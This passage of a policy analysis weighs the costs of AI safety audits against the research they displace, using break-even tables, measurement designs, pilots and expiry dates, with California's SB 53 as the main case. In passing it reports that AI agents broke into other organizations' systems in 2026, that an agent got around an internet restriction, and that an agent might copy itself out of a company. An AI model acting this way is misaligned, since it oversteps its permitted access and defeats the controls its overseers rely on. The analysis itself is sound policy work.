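The result depends on five inputs, and the table shows how it changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. The ranges are invented too.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Break-even probability |
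|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for the audit | 20,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 | 16% to 47% |
| Business-as-usual share | 30% | 60% down to 10% | 18% to 40% |
| Researchers' share of the additional hours | 60% | 20% to 80% | 10% to 41% |
| Value of the displaced work, compared with average research | 1 | 0.25 to 2 | 8% to 62% |
| Benefit of a working audit, in researcher-years | 15 | 45 down to 5 | 10% to 93% |

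Doubling any one of the hours, the researchers' share or the value of their work doubles the break-even probability, and doubling the benefit of a working audit halves it. At 30%, the business-as-usual share has less effect. Raising it by a tenth, to 33%, lowers the break-even probability by only about 4%.

How much each input matters therefore depends mainly on how uncertain it is. A developer could measure the hours and the researchers' share by keeping records, and could probably estimate the business-as-usual share fairly well. The value of the displaced work and the benefit of a working audit are much harder to estimate. Even if the 4.7 researcher-years were exactly right, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 3% to 187% given the ranges for these two inputs. A figure above 100% means that even an audit certain to work would add less safety than the work it displaced would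 have.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

US federal agencies can use the same reasoning when they know what a rule costs but can't put a number on its benefits. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help with decisions that political appointees ultimately make. For example, if a rule costs $90 million a year and the agency values each life saved at $9 million, the rule has to save ten lives a year to break even. The agency then only has to judge whether the rule is likely to save more than ten, without predicting the exact number.

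The White House's Office of Management and Budget recommends the method, which it calls "threshold analysis", as an aid to judgment rather than a test every rule must pass. Its guidance for agencies, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. The office replaced that version in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

A break-even analysis can show how much a rule's unquantified benefits would have to be worth for the rule to justify its cost, but somebody still has to decide whether they are worth that much. Sunstein (2024) describes how the Department of Transportation used such benefits to defend a federal rule on what drivers can see behind their cars. Many of the people at risk are very young children, so the standard value of $9 million per life might be too low. Sometimes the driver who hits a child is the child's own parent, who then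 suffers for life. Better visibility also makes parking easier.

Courts haven't always required regulators to quantify a rule's effects. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulator's rule on data collection even though the regulator had described the benefits only in words. The judges wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Circular A-4 is guidance for federal agencies, so state legislators who write AI safety laws don't have to follow it.

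A break-even figure is most useful when it is very low or very high. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 programs meant to save lives and found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to a life usually didn't change the conclusion. The programs differed so much in cost per life saved that most were clearly good or clearly bad value. Some AI safety duties may be equally clear. If an incident report takes an engineer two days and could warn other developers about a serious flaw, it would pass the break-even test under almost any assumptions. The audit in the example, with a break-even figure of 31%, is less clear, and better measurements could change the answer.

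### Recording time and postponed projects

The simplest measurement is a time diary. Software could prompt each researcher at random moments to record what she is working on, which is more reliable than having her manager guess at the end of the year. If 40 researchers answered five times a day for 20 working days, the company would have 4,000 answers. At half a minute each, answering would take about 33 hours in total, less than 0.5% of the 8,400 hours in the example.

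A diary shows whose time the audit takes and when. It doesn't show what the researchers would otherwise have done, and the labels they give their tasks may be unreliable. A researcher who tests a safeguard because an auditor will ask about it might call the work research or compliance, and either label would be partly right. She may feel pressure to choose one of them if her company wants the law repealed or wants credit for its safety spending. Having researchers record the task itself ("tested whether the monitor catches copied files") and letting an outsider classify it would make the labels more reliable.

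A safety team can keep a log of postponed projects to estimate what it would have done without an audit. Before the audit starts, the team lists its planned projects for the next six months in order of priority, with the staff time each needs. It gives a dated copy to someone who can't change it. When a project slips, the team records the reason and who was unavailable.

Teams often miss their plans without any audit, so the log should be compared with records from periods when there was no audit. If a team normally finishes 70% of its planned projects on time and finishes 50% during an audit, the audit might account for the 20-point difference. There would be no drop to attribute to the audit if the team normally finished 50%.

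The log also gives some evidence of the value of displaced work. Outside researchers could rank the postponed and completed projects by importance without knowing which was which. The ranking would show whether the team had postponed its least or most important projects.

If a team runs a postponed security test three months late and finds two serious flaws, the delay left the company exposed to each flaw for three extra months, or six flaw-months in total. This measures the loss more accurately than the full value of the test would, because the company did eventually get the results. If the test finds nothing, the delay probably did little harm.

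### Comparing developers

Diaries and logs depend on what staff at one company report. Comparing companies would reduce that problem, but very few frontier developers exist.

Researchers could estimate the effect of the state AI laws' heavier duties by comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Commission describes this method using grants that go only to students who score at least 50 out of 100. Students who score 50 to 54 are probably much like those who score 45 to 49, so a later difference between the two groups is likely to come from the grant. The comparison of developers would estimate the effect on companies with revenue near $500 million. Researchers could learn little from it about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenue is far higher.

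The method also needs a good number of companies just above and just below the threshold. The European Union has a directive on airport charges for airports with more than 5 million passengers a year, but researchers found too few airports near that threshold, so they instead compared how charges changed over time at large and small airports. There may be only two or three frontier developers with revenue close to $500 million, or none. Such a company could also delay a contract to stay below the threshold for another year, and then the companies on either side would no longer be alike.

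Comparing the growth of safety research at regulated and exempt developers measures displacement only if research would have grown equally fast in both groups without the law. Suppose research hours rise by 10% at developers subject to a new law and by 25% at smaller ones that are exempt. Young companies tend to grow faster anyway, so much of the 15-point gap might have appeared without the law.

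When a law reaches some companies before others, researchers can compare those already covered with those still waiting. The American laws don't allow this, even though they start in different years, because the dates differ by state rather than by company. Each law takes effect on the same day for every large developer that does business in all three states. Illinois could create a comparison by choosing half the developers by lottery and starting their audits a year later. The later group might prepare early, though, which would make the difference look smaller.

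When a law covers everyone at once, researchers can sometimes compare companies it affects more with companies it affects less. The European Commission gives the example of a directive that made public bodies pay their bills faster, which mattered most to industries that sell a lot to governments. Similarly, an AI developer whose framework already met most of a law's requirements has less new work than one that had no framework. However, the developer with the thorough framework may also have a better safety team, and its research might suffer less for that reason.

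Random assignment would be the most convincing design. A state could still audit every developer by giving them all a basic review of their documents and choosing by lottery which ones also get a team that tries to break through their safeguards. A study could then estimate how the additional testing affects research time and the number of flaws, but not the effects of the basic audit.

With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the deeper audit. Even if all three lost more research time than any of the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. With four developers it would happen one time in six. And real results would rarely be that tidy. Suppose safety research hours at a typical developer vary by 20% from year to year for unrelated reasons. With three developers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

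20% × √(2/3) = 16%

so an audit that cut research by 5% would be invisible. For a 5% cut to be just twice the standard error, each group would need about 128 developers. The Californian study of random workplace inspections had 409 in each.

Randomizing within each company would provide more cases. If six developers each have ten environments for testing AI agents, auditors could choose five at random in each company and try to break out of them. Comparing the 60 environments a few months later would show whether the attempts led engineers to fix more flaws. This comparison would measure displacement badly, because the same engineers look after all ten environments in a company and may take time from one to work on another. To measure displacement, auditors could visit in randomly chosen months and compare how much research the team finished in months with and without visits. The comparison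 should run long enough to include work that the team caught up on later.

Even with good data from every developer, a study could also miss work displaced at a lab other than the one audited. The European Commission warns that a training program can help its participants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, leaving total employment unchanged. Similarly, if a developer got through an audit by hiring evaluators from an exempt lab, a study of that developer would show no displacement. If the study used the exempt lab as the comparison group, the audit might appear to have increased research.

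### Lives lost through badly chosen spending

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to measure what the United States gives up by spending its safety money badly. They looked at 185 measures, from cancer screening to bans on asbestos products, and collected data on what each one cost, how many lives it saved and how widely it was already used. They then calculated which combination would save the most lives for the same total spending. According to Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, they concluded that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year, or save the same number as before for $31.1 billion less.

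The possible gain was so large because the cost of saving a year of life varied so widely between measures. Tengs and other colleagues had gathered cost figures for 587 measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved, but the range ran from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost more than $10 billion per year of life. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs put heart transplants at $158,000 per year of life and controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants at $5.4 million. At those rates, the $2.8 million spent each year on the emission controls bought about half a year of life, and would have bought nearly 18 years if spent on transplants.

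A developer could make a similar table of its safety activities, with the hours each one takes, the evidence that it reduces risk, and how fully staff carry it out. It could then estimate how much safer the company would be if it spent the same hours differently. This approach is useful because it compares required and voluntary work in one list, so it can reveal weak research projects as well as weak audits.

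Heinzerling, a law professor who opposed Graham's appointment as the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, found a serious fault in the study. The Environmental Protection Agency had put into effect only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures, but Tengs said that the study had treated just 20 of all 185 measures as entirely unused. The study therefore counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly or fully in use although no agency required them, so Tengs and Graham had in effect taken money for better uses from measures on which nobody was spending it.

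Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the measures without a rule, and that the experts she interviewed had thought so. Heinzerling considered this implausible for measures that cost a company millions and mostly benefit other people. She shows how much an assumption about what companies would have done anyway can change an estimate of opportunity cost, though she doesn't offer a corrected total or prove that the rest of the country's safety spending was well chosen. An AI study would make the same mistake if it counted 20,000 hours for an audit that a developer had barely prepared for, or treated research as displaced when the developer's managers had never intended to fund it.

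Less than 2% of the additional lives saved in the study came from shifting spending within the Environmental Protection Agency, so the agency could have achieved very little of the gain alone. Likewise, a state that drops an audit requirement can't turn the lawyers' hours it frees into research on AI agents, or move them to a different company.

Average costs can also be a poor guide to what more spending would achieve. More money for heart transplants wouldn't buy more years of life at $158,000 each if there were no more donor hearts. Similarly, ten more researcher-years may achieve less than the last ten did if the team has already done the easy projects or has no one left to supervise new ones.

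### When the research is unproven too

Researcher-years provide a common unit for comparing the audit with the research it displaces, but they obscure the fact that nobody knows what a researcher-year achieves, and most of the research is as unproven as the audit.

If safety research turns out to be half as productive as expected, but a working audit prevents as many accidents as expected, the audit is worth 30 researcher-years instead of 15, and the break-even probability falls from 31% to 16%. If both turn out to be half as useful as expected, the probability stays at 31%. The second case is plausible because people may misunderstand how the next serious accident will happen, in which case auditors will check the wrong safeguards and researchers will improve those same safeguards. The ratio of the audit's value to that of research can therefore be less uncertain than either value, although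 nobody can assume that it is.

A developer could at least judge audits and safety research by the same standard, the number of changes each leads to, using its own records. Suppose it reviews 20 safety projects, each of which took one researcher-year, and finds that five led to a repaired safeguard or a changed decision about a model. That is a quarter of a change per researcher-year, so an audit that displaces 4.7 researcher-years would have to lead to about 1.2 such changes to break even. The developer wouldn't need to estimate how many accidents each change prevents, provided the changes from audits and research are about equally important.

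This count favors work with quick results. A project on detecting deception in future models might change nothing for three years and then affect every developer, including those that didn't pay for it. Its value may also depend on rare successes. If one project in 50 is worth more than the other 49 together, a review of 20 projects will miss it about two times in three, and the average will then look far too low. But people can use the same argument to defend any research, however unpromising. Audits can have rare successes too, and finding one flaw that would have let an agent copy itself out of the company would justify many audits that found nothing important.

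Gan's model of computing power suggests that the unknown most worth investigating is whether safety research also makes models more capable. He considers a regulator who must fix the share of computing power spent on safety before learning how safety research works. For each rule, he calculates the "regret" under each possibility, meaning how far the result falls short of the best the regulator could have done by knowing in advance how the research works. He then picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. In the cases he tested, committing early to a constant share caused little regret, so better knowledge of the research would have improved the choice only slightly. The exception was research that also makes models more capable, because it changes the burden a rule imposes and therefore which rules are feasible.

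Gan tested only a limited set of rules and assumed the values he used for safety research, so his result is a hint about priorities. Some safety research, such as work on making models follow instructions more reliably, also makes them more useful and may speed up their development. Postponing it might reduce safety by less than the lost hours suggest. Gan's result therefore suggests adding to the log of postponed projects whether the team expects each one to have this side effect. The team could record this when it first lists each project, before anyone knows which projects the audit will delay.

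## Is it better to require a practice now, test it first or wait?

Most of the measurements in the last section would take a year or more. In the meantime, legislators can require a practice anyway, test it on a small scale, or wait. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared". The passage appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing on the bill.

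California has tried waiting. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits, a way to shut models down and reasonable safeguards before release. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. He convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, took effect in January 2026, more than a year after the veto. It is less strict than SB 1047 partly because of the experts' evidence and partly because legislators cut the bill back to satisfy its opponents.

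### What waiting costs

If a practice works, each year of waiting loses its net benefit for that year. In the audit example, a working audit was worth 15 researcher-years of safety research a year and displaced 4.7, so each year of delay would lose the equivalent of 10.3 researcher-years.

Evidence can also arrive too late to be useful. Ontario made hospitals report on surgical checklists from 2010, and the study of the results came out in 2014. Surgery had changed little by then, so the results were still useful. A four-year AI study that began with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, would come out in 2027. It might still show whether outside auditors find flaws that a company's staff miss. But it would be of little help in working out how to contain agents that can break into other companies' computers, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

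Companies may also become less careful while legislators wait. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If so, the business-as-usual share shrinks over time, and a requirement that would add little today might add a lot in two years. But SB 53 offers limited protection against this, because it lets developers drop such commitments if they publish their reasons within 30 days. In the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

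Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible rules. If they start only when the danger is obvious, it may be too late for a measured response, and they might regulate harshly and badly, hurting companies without protecting the public. Bullock (2026) thinks companies might therefore prefer a government that can regulate competently, in case the public suddenly demands action.

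The events of 2026 partly support this prediction. After agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, Newsom's new panel proposed emergency shutdown powers and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. But SB 53, a light early law, was already in force and hadn't prevented calls for a stricter one. Rules written after an accident can also be better, because legislators know more about what went wrong.

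### The pauses after the break-ins

The break-ins also interrupted the developers' own work:

- OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until August 28.
- Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
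- In September, after another agent got around an internet restriction, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, apart from some exceptions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Both companies presumably moved engineers onto repairs as well, but the pauses are easier to date than the reassignments.

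Stricter rules earlier might not have prevented the break-ins or this lost time, since both companies already had safety frameworks. If a rule had one chance in four of preventing a two-week pause, it would have saved half a week on average. Complying with it would also have taken time. Somebody has to secure the test environments whether a law requires it in 2025 or an accident forces it in 2026, so waiting adds only the extra burden of doing that work late and in a hurry.

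OpenAI might have slowed down even without a break-in. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework.

Most of the paused work was not safety work. A two-week delay in training a stronger model costs OpenAI money, but it may give safety researchers time to catch up. The evaluations that Anthropic stopped were safety work, however, and an accident rather than a law displaced them. A comparison between a requirement and the research it displaces should therefore also count the safety work that accidents interrupt. The lengths of the pauses don't reflect the harm to the organizations whose systems the agents entered, so they could understate the losses from waiting as easily as overstate them.

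### What acting early costs

A rule can remain in force long after the reason for it has gone. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is harder to change than people expect. They also say that governments have a poor record of regulating ahead of technological change. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made most of the act obsolete.

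They also argue that SB 1047 would have gone out of date within months. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. The bill would still have covered the most expensive American models, so "obsolete" is too strong, but legislators would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

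The time needed to meet a requirement can also grow after it is imposed. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. By 2014, the average study took 1,675 days (about 4.6 years), according to a government report cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper by O'Keefe and Frazier. Some of that time may have gone to other permits and disputes, but a legislator reading the original requirement would have had trouble predicting that studies would take so long.

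A poor practice can also become the standard. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If three leading developers adopt the same weak test for dangerous capabilities, a fourth will find it easier to copy the test than to explain why it uses something else. Auditors then learn to check for the test, and software companies sell tools to run it. By the time someone shows that it misses most dangerous models, developers, auditors and software companies all have a reason to keep it, and people are usually reluctant to remove safety activities anyway.

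### Can a large enough danger justify almost any measure?

Winter and Bullock think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. If so, they argue, governments should do "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" of a good outcome. Even a program with a 95% chance of wasting its money would then, in their view, be worth it a thousand times over.

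They make this claim about public money, effort and political capital. They make an exception for costs to innovation and warn against measures that backfire. But the same argument could be used to defend almost any requirement on developers, and there it runs into displacement. Let S be the cost of a catastrophe and M the money spent on a requirement. With p, B and V as before,

net value = S × (pB − V) − M

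A large S makes M unimportant, but it multiplies V and pB equally. If the displaced work would have reduced risk more than the requirement does, a larger danger makes the requirement worse.

Suppose an audit has a 5% chance of working and would then cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected effect is 0.005 points. If it displaces research that would have cut the chance by 0.01 points, the comparison looks like this:

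| Cost of the catastrophe | Expected gain from the audit | Expected loss from displaced research | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| $100 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion | −$5 billion |

Some scholars think that even a small chance of extinction justifies strict precautions, because the loss would be infinite. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could be just as large, for example if it prevented a nuclear war. If so, the size of the possible loss isn't enough to justify the precautions.

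Their claim holds when V is close to zero, as it may be if a government pays for secure computers or trains people who would otherwise have worked in another field. It is less reliable when the government hires experienced evaluators, as they also want it to do. In the 2025 count of safety researchers, the UK's AI Security Institute already employed about one in twelve of the world's technical specialists. Those people may do more good there than at a company, but they still had to give up their previous work.

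The burden on developers can also be larger than it looks. Winter and Bullock describe the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months, but the department itself estimates that the rule would take each company 1,000 hours a year. Each company has to collect the information before it can send the email.

### Pilots and expiry dates

A legislature has options between a permanent requirement and no requirement. It could test the practice in a small pilot and require it everywhere only if it works. Or it could require the practice now but have the requirement expire unless legislators renew it.

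The audit example can be used to compare these options over five years. Assume that one year is enough to learn whether the audit works, and that the pilot takes one researcher-year and adds no safety of its own. The table shows the expected gain in researcher-years:

| Policy | 20% chance of working | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent audit now | −8.5 | 6.5 | 29.0 |
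| One-year pilot, then an audit if it works | 7.2 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Audit now, ending after a year if it fails | 6.5 | 17.8 | 34.6 |

A pilot is best when the audit is unlikely to work, because only a few people waste their time if it fails. Once the chance of success passes about 25%, it is better to require the audit immediately, with an expiry date. A permanent audit is never the best choice in this example, because it keeps taking researchers' time even after everyone knows it has failed.

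The last row assumes that a failed audit ends. Legislators might renew it because nobody wants to be blamed for the next accident. With a 40% chance of success, the pilot becomes the better choice if the chance that a failed audit is renewed is more than about 20%.

The value of a pilot also depends on whether its results are clear enough to use. If they aren't, and the state then requires the audit anyway, the gain at a 40% chance falls to 4.2, less than the 6.5 from requiring it at the start. This is a real risk with AI, because a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that an audit works. A pilot would have to count something more frequent, such as escapes from a test environment, and the state should decide beforehand what result would count as success.

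A drawback of expiry dates is that a useful requirement could lapse because the legislature was deadlocked, or because companies lobbied harder than everyone else at renewal time. A company that expects a rule to expire may also do the minimum instead of hiring permanent staff. Putting an expiry date only on the duty whose benefit is least certain would reduce both risks. For example, a yearly audit requirement could lapse after three rounds unless the audits had led developers to repair safeguards, while incident reporting stayed mandatory.

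California has scheduled reviews but set no expiry date for these duties. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions yearly. The department doesn't have to assess whether frameworks make developers safer, although its review would be a natural time to do so.

### One report for several regulators

Regulators can also save developers time by accepting each other's reports. SB 53 already avoids some duplication by letting developers reuse their system cards and by stopping cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Office of Emergency Services can also decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document meets California's standard, provided it is at least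 as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk.

This provision doesn't extend to reports for other states, but a single incident report could probably serve both California and New York if the two states agreed on its contents. The developer would file it within New York's 72-hour deadline, which would also meet California's 15-day deadline. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so the first version could be short.

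A shared report saves only the repeated work. If engineers need 40 hours to find out what happened and each of three regulators' forms takes another 10, separate reports take 70 hours and a shared one takes 50. The investigation still takes 40 hours, and it is the part most likely to involve people who could be fixing the problem.

A shared form can also spread a mistake. If three states use the same form and it leaves out near misses, all three will overlook incidents that one of them might have noticed by asking different questions. Regulators could agree on a common core of questions and let each state add a few.

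### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but both expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. Future systems could test other models, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. As AI improved, reaching any given level of safety would then cost less, even if the law stayed the same.

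Automating compliance helps only if the tools exist before the rules take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest "automatability triggers", which delay a requirement until AI can do most of the work of meeting it. Their example is a law against exporting models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after an official found that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to be available to every company for no more than $10,000 per test, wrongly clear at most 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless ones. A company that used an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections.

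A trigger would protect small developers better than a revenue threshold, because it limits the cost for everyone. It would also give companies a reason to build the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait or guard a building, and that some tests need people. They also acknowledge that a company might give a tool misleading information, and that the law will take effect too late if dangerous models arrive before the tool.

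Under their sample trigger, that delay could be long. To be reasonably sure that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. There may not be even one such model, and Karnofsky saw no compelling evidence either way on whether Anthropic's own models are dangerous.

Even a tool that met the standard would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If 10 models out of 1,000 were dangerous, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10 harmless ones, so about half the companies it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

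Automating paperwork reduces V, but it may reduce B as well. Karnofsky valued Anthropic's report on its safeguards for what staff learned while writing it. If an AI system had written the report from existing files, staff would have saved time but might have learned nothing.

In the audit example, suppose AI does 80% of the researchers' share of the work. The displaced work falls from 4.7 researcher-years to 0.94. If a working audit is still worth 15 researcher-years, the break-even probability drops from 31% to about 6%. If the audit's value also falls by 80%, to 3 researcher-years, the break-even probability stays at 31%.

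Which of these happens probably depends on the task. An AI system that spends a night trying to break out of a test environment is doing technical work, and a developer can do more of that work if it becomes cheaper. When the system updates last quarter's report for this quarter, it saves someone a dull job but finds no flaws. A regulator could ask for the results of such tests and drop the routine reports.

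Automation could also make reports longer. Construction companies' safety statements grew too long for anyone to read even when people had to write them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators use AI to read what companies' AI systems write, though they accept that people should keep some of these tasks. That would be efficient, but if only AI handled a report, no engineer or official would notice that the monitoring doesn't work. Having an engineer answer a few unscripted questions about each report would be a quick way to check that somebody understands it.

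### The audit that California proposed and dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have written an audit requirement into law but delayed its start until January 1, 2030. From then on, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to check.

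The second task was more promising, because an auditor who had to point out vague wording would have made it harder for a developer to call its existing setup "isolated" and change nothing. But the clause didn't require the auditor to judge whether the protocol was any good, so a developer could have passed with a clear but weak one.

The public would have seen little of the result. The auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the attorney general, whose yearly report would have combined and anonymized the findings, so readers couldn't have compared developers.

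The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the delay to a shortage of auditors. Commenters on the experts' draft report had said that outside evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The committee thought the state should help create a market for audits, and that four years would be enough time for one to develop.

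A rough calculation suggests that delaying an audit requirement could reduce the share of evaluators it takes up. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had about 100 people between them in 2025. If auditing eight developers takes 20 full-time specialists, the audits would have occupied a fifth of that group. Technical safety staff worldwide roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the number of evaluators keeps growing at that rate, the share would fall to about 12% in January 2028 and 7% in January 2030.

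But the increase depends on evaluators having a reason to hire and train people, and a fixed date gives them a much stronger one than an indefinite postponement. For the delay to help, the requirement therefore had to stay in the bill.

Legislators removed the 2030 audit requirement, a change the September analysis lists first among several made "to address opposition concerns". Delaying the audits until 2030 had already answered the objection that there weren't enough auditors, so either the delay didn't persuade opponents or they had other objections, such as the cost or the loss of control. The same changes removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which left outside auditors and testers without those protections.

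Dropping the audit clause can't have contributed to the break-ins of 2026, because the first audit would still have been more than three years away. California did lose the early signal to auditors, but it has since regained part of it through its new laws on who may audit AI systems and through the Illinois audits, which begin in January 2028. The Illinois audits start two years earlier than California had planned, and auditors got less than two years to prepare, so the first ones may draw more heavily than California's would have on people who would otherwise be testing models or doing research.

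California could also treat Illinois's audits as a pilot. The large developers that operate in both states will go through them anyway, so California could see what the auditors find before deciding whether to require its own. Almost all the large developers will be audited, which leaves no similar unaudited group to compare them with. California could instead compare the same developers before and after the audits begin, but only if someone records their research hours and known safeguard failures during 2027.
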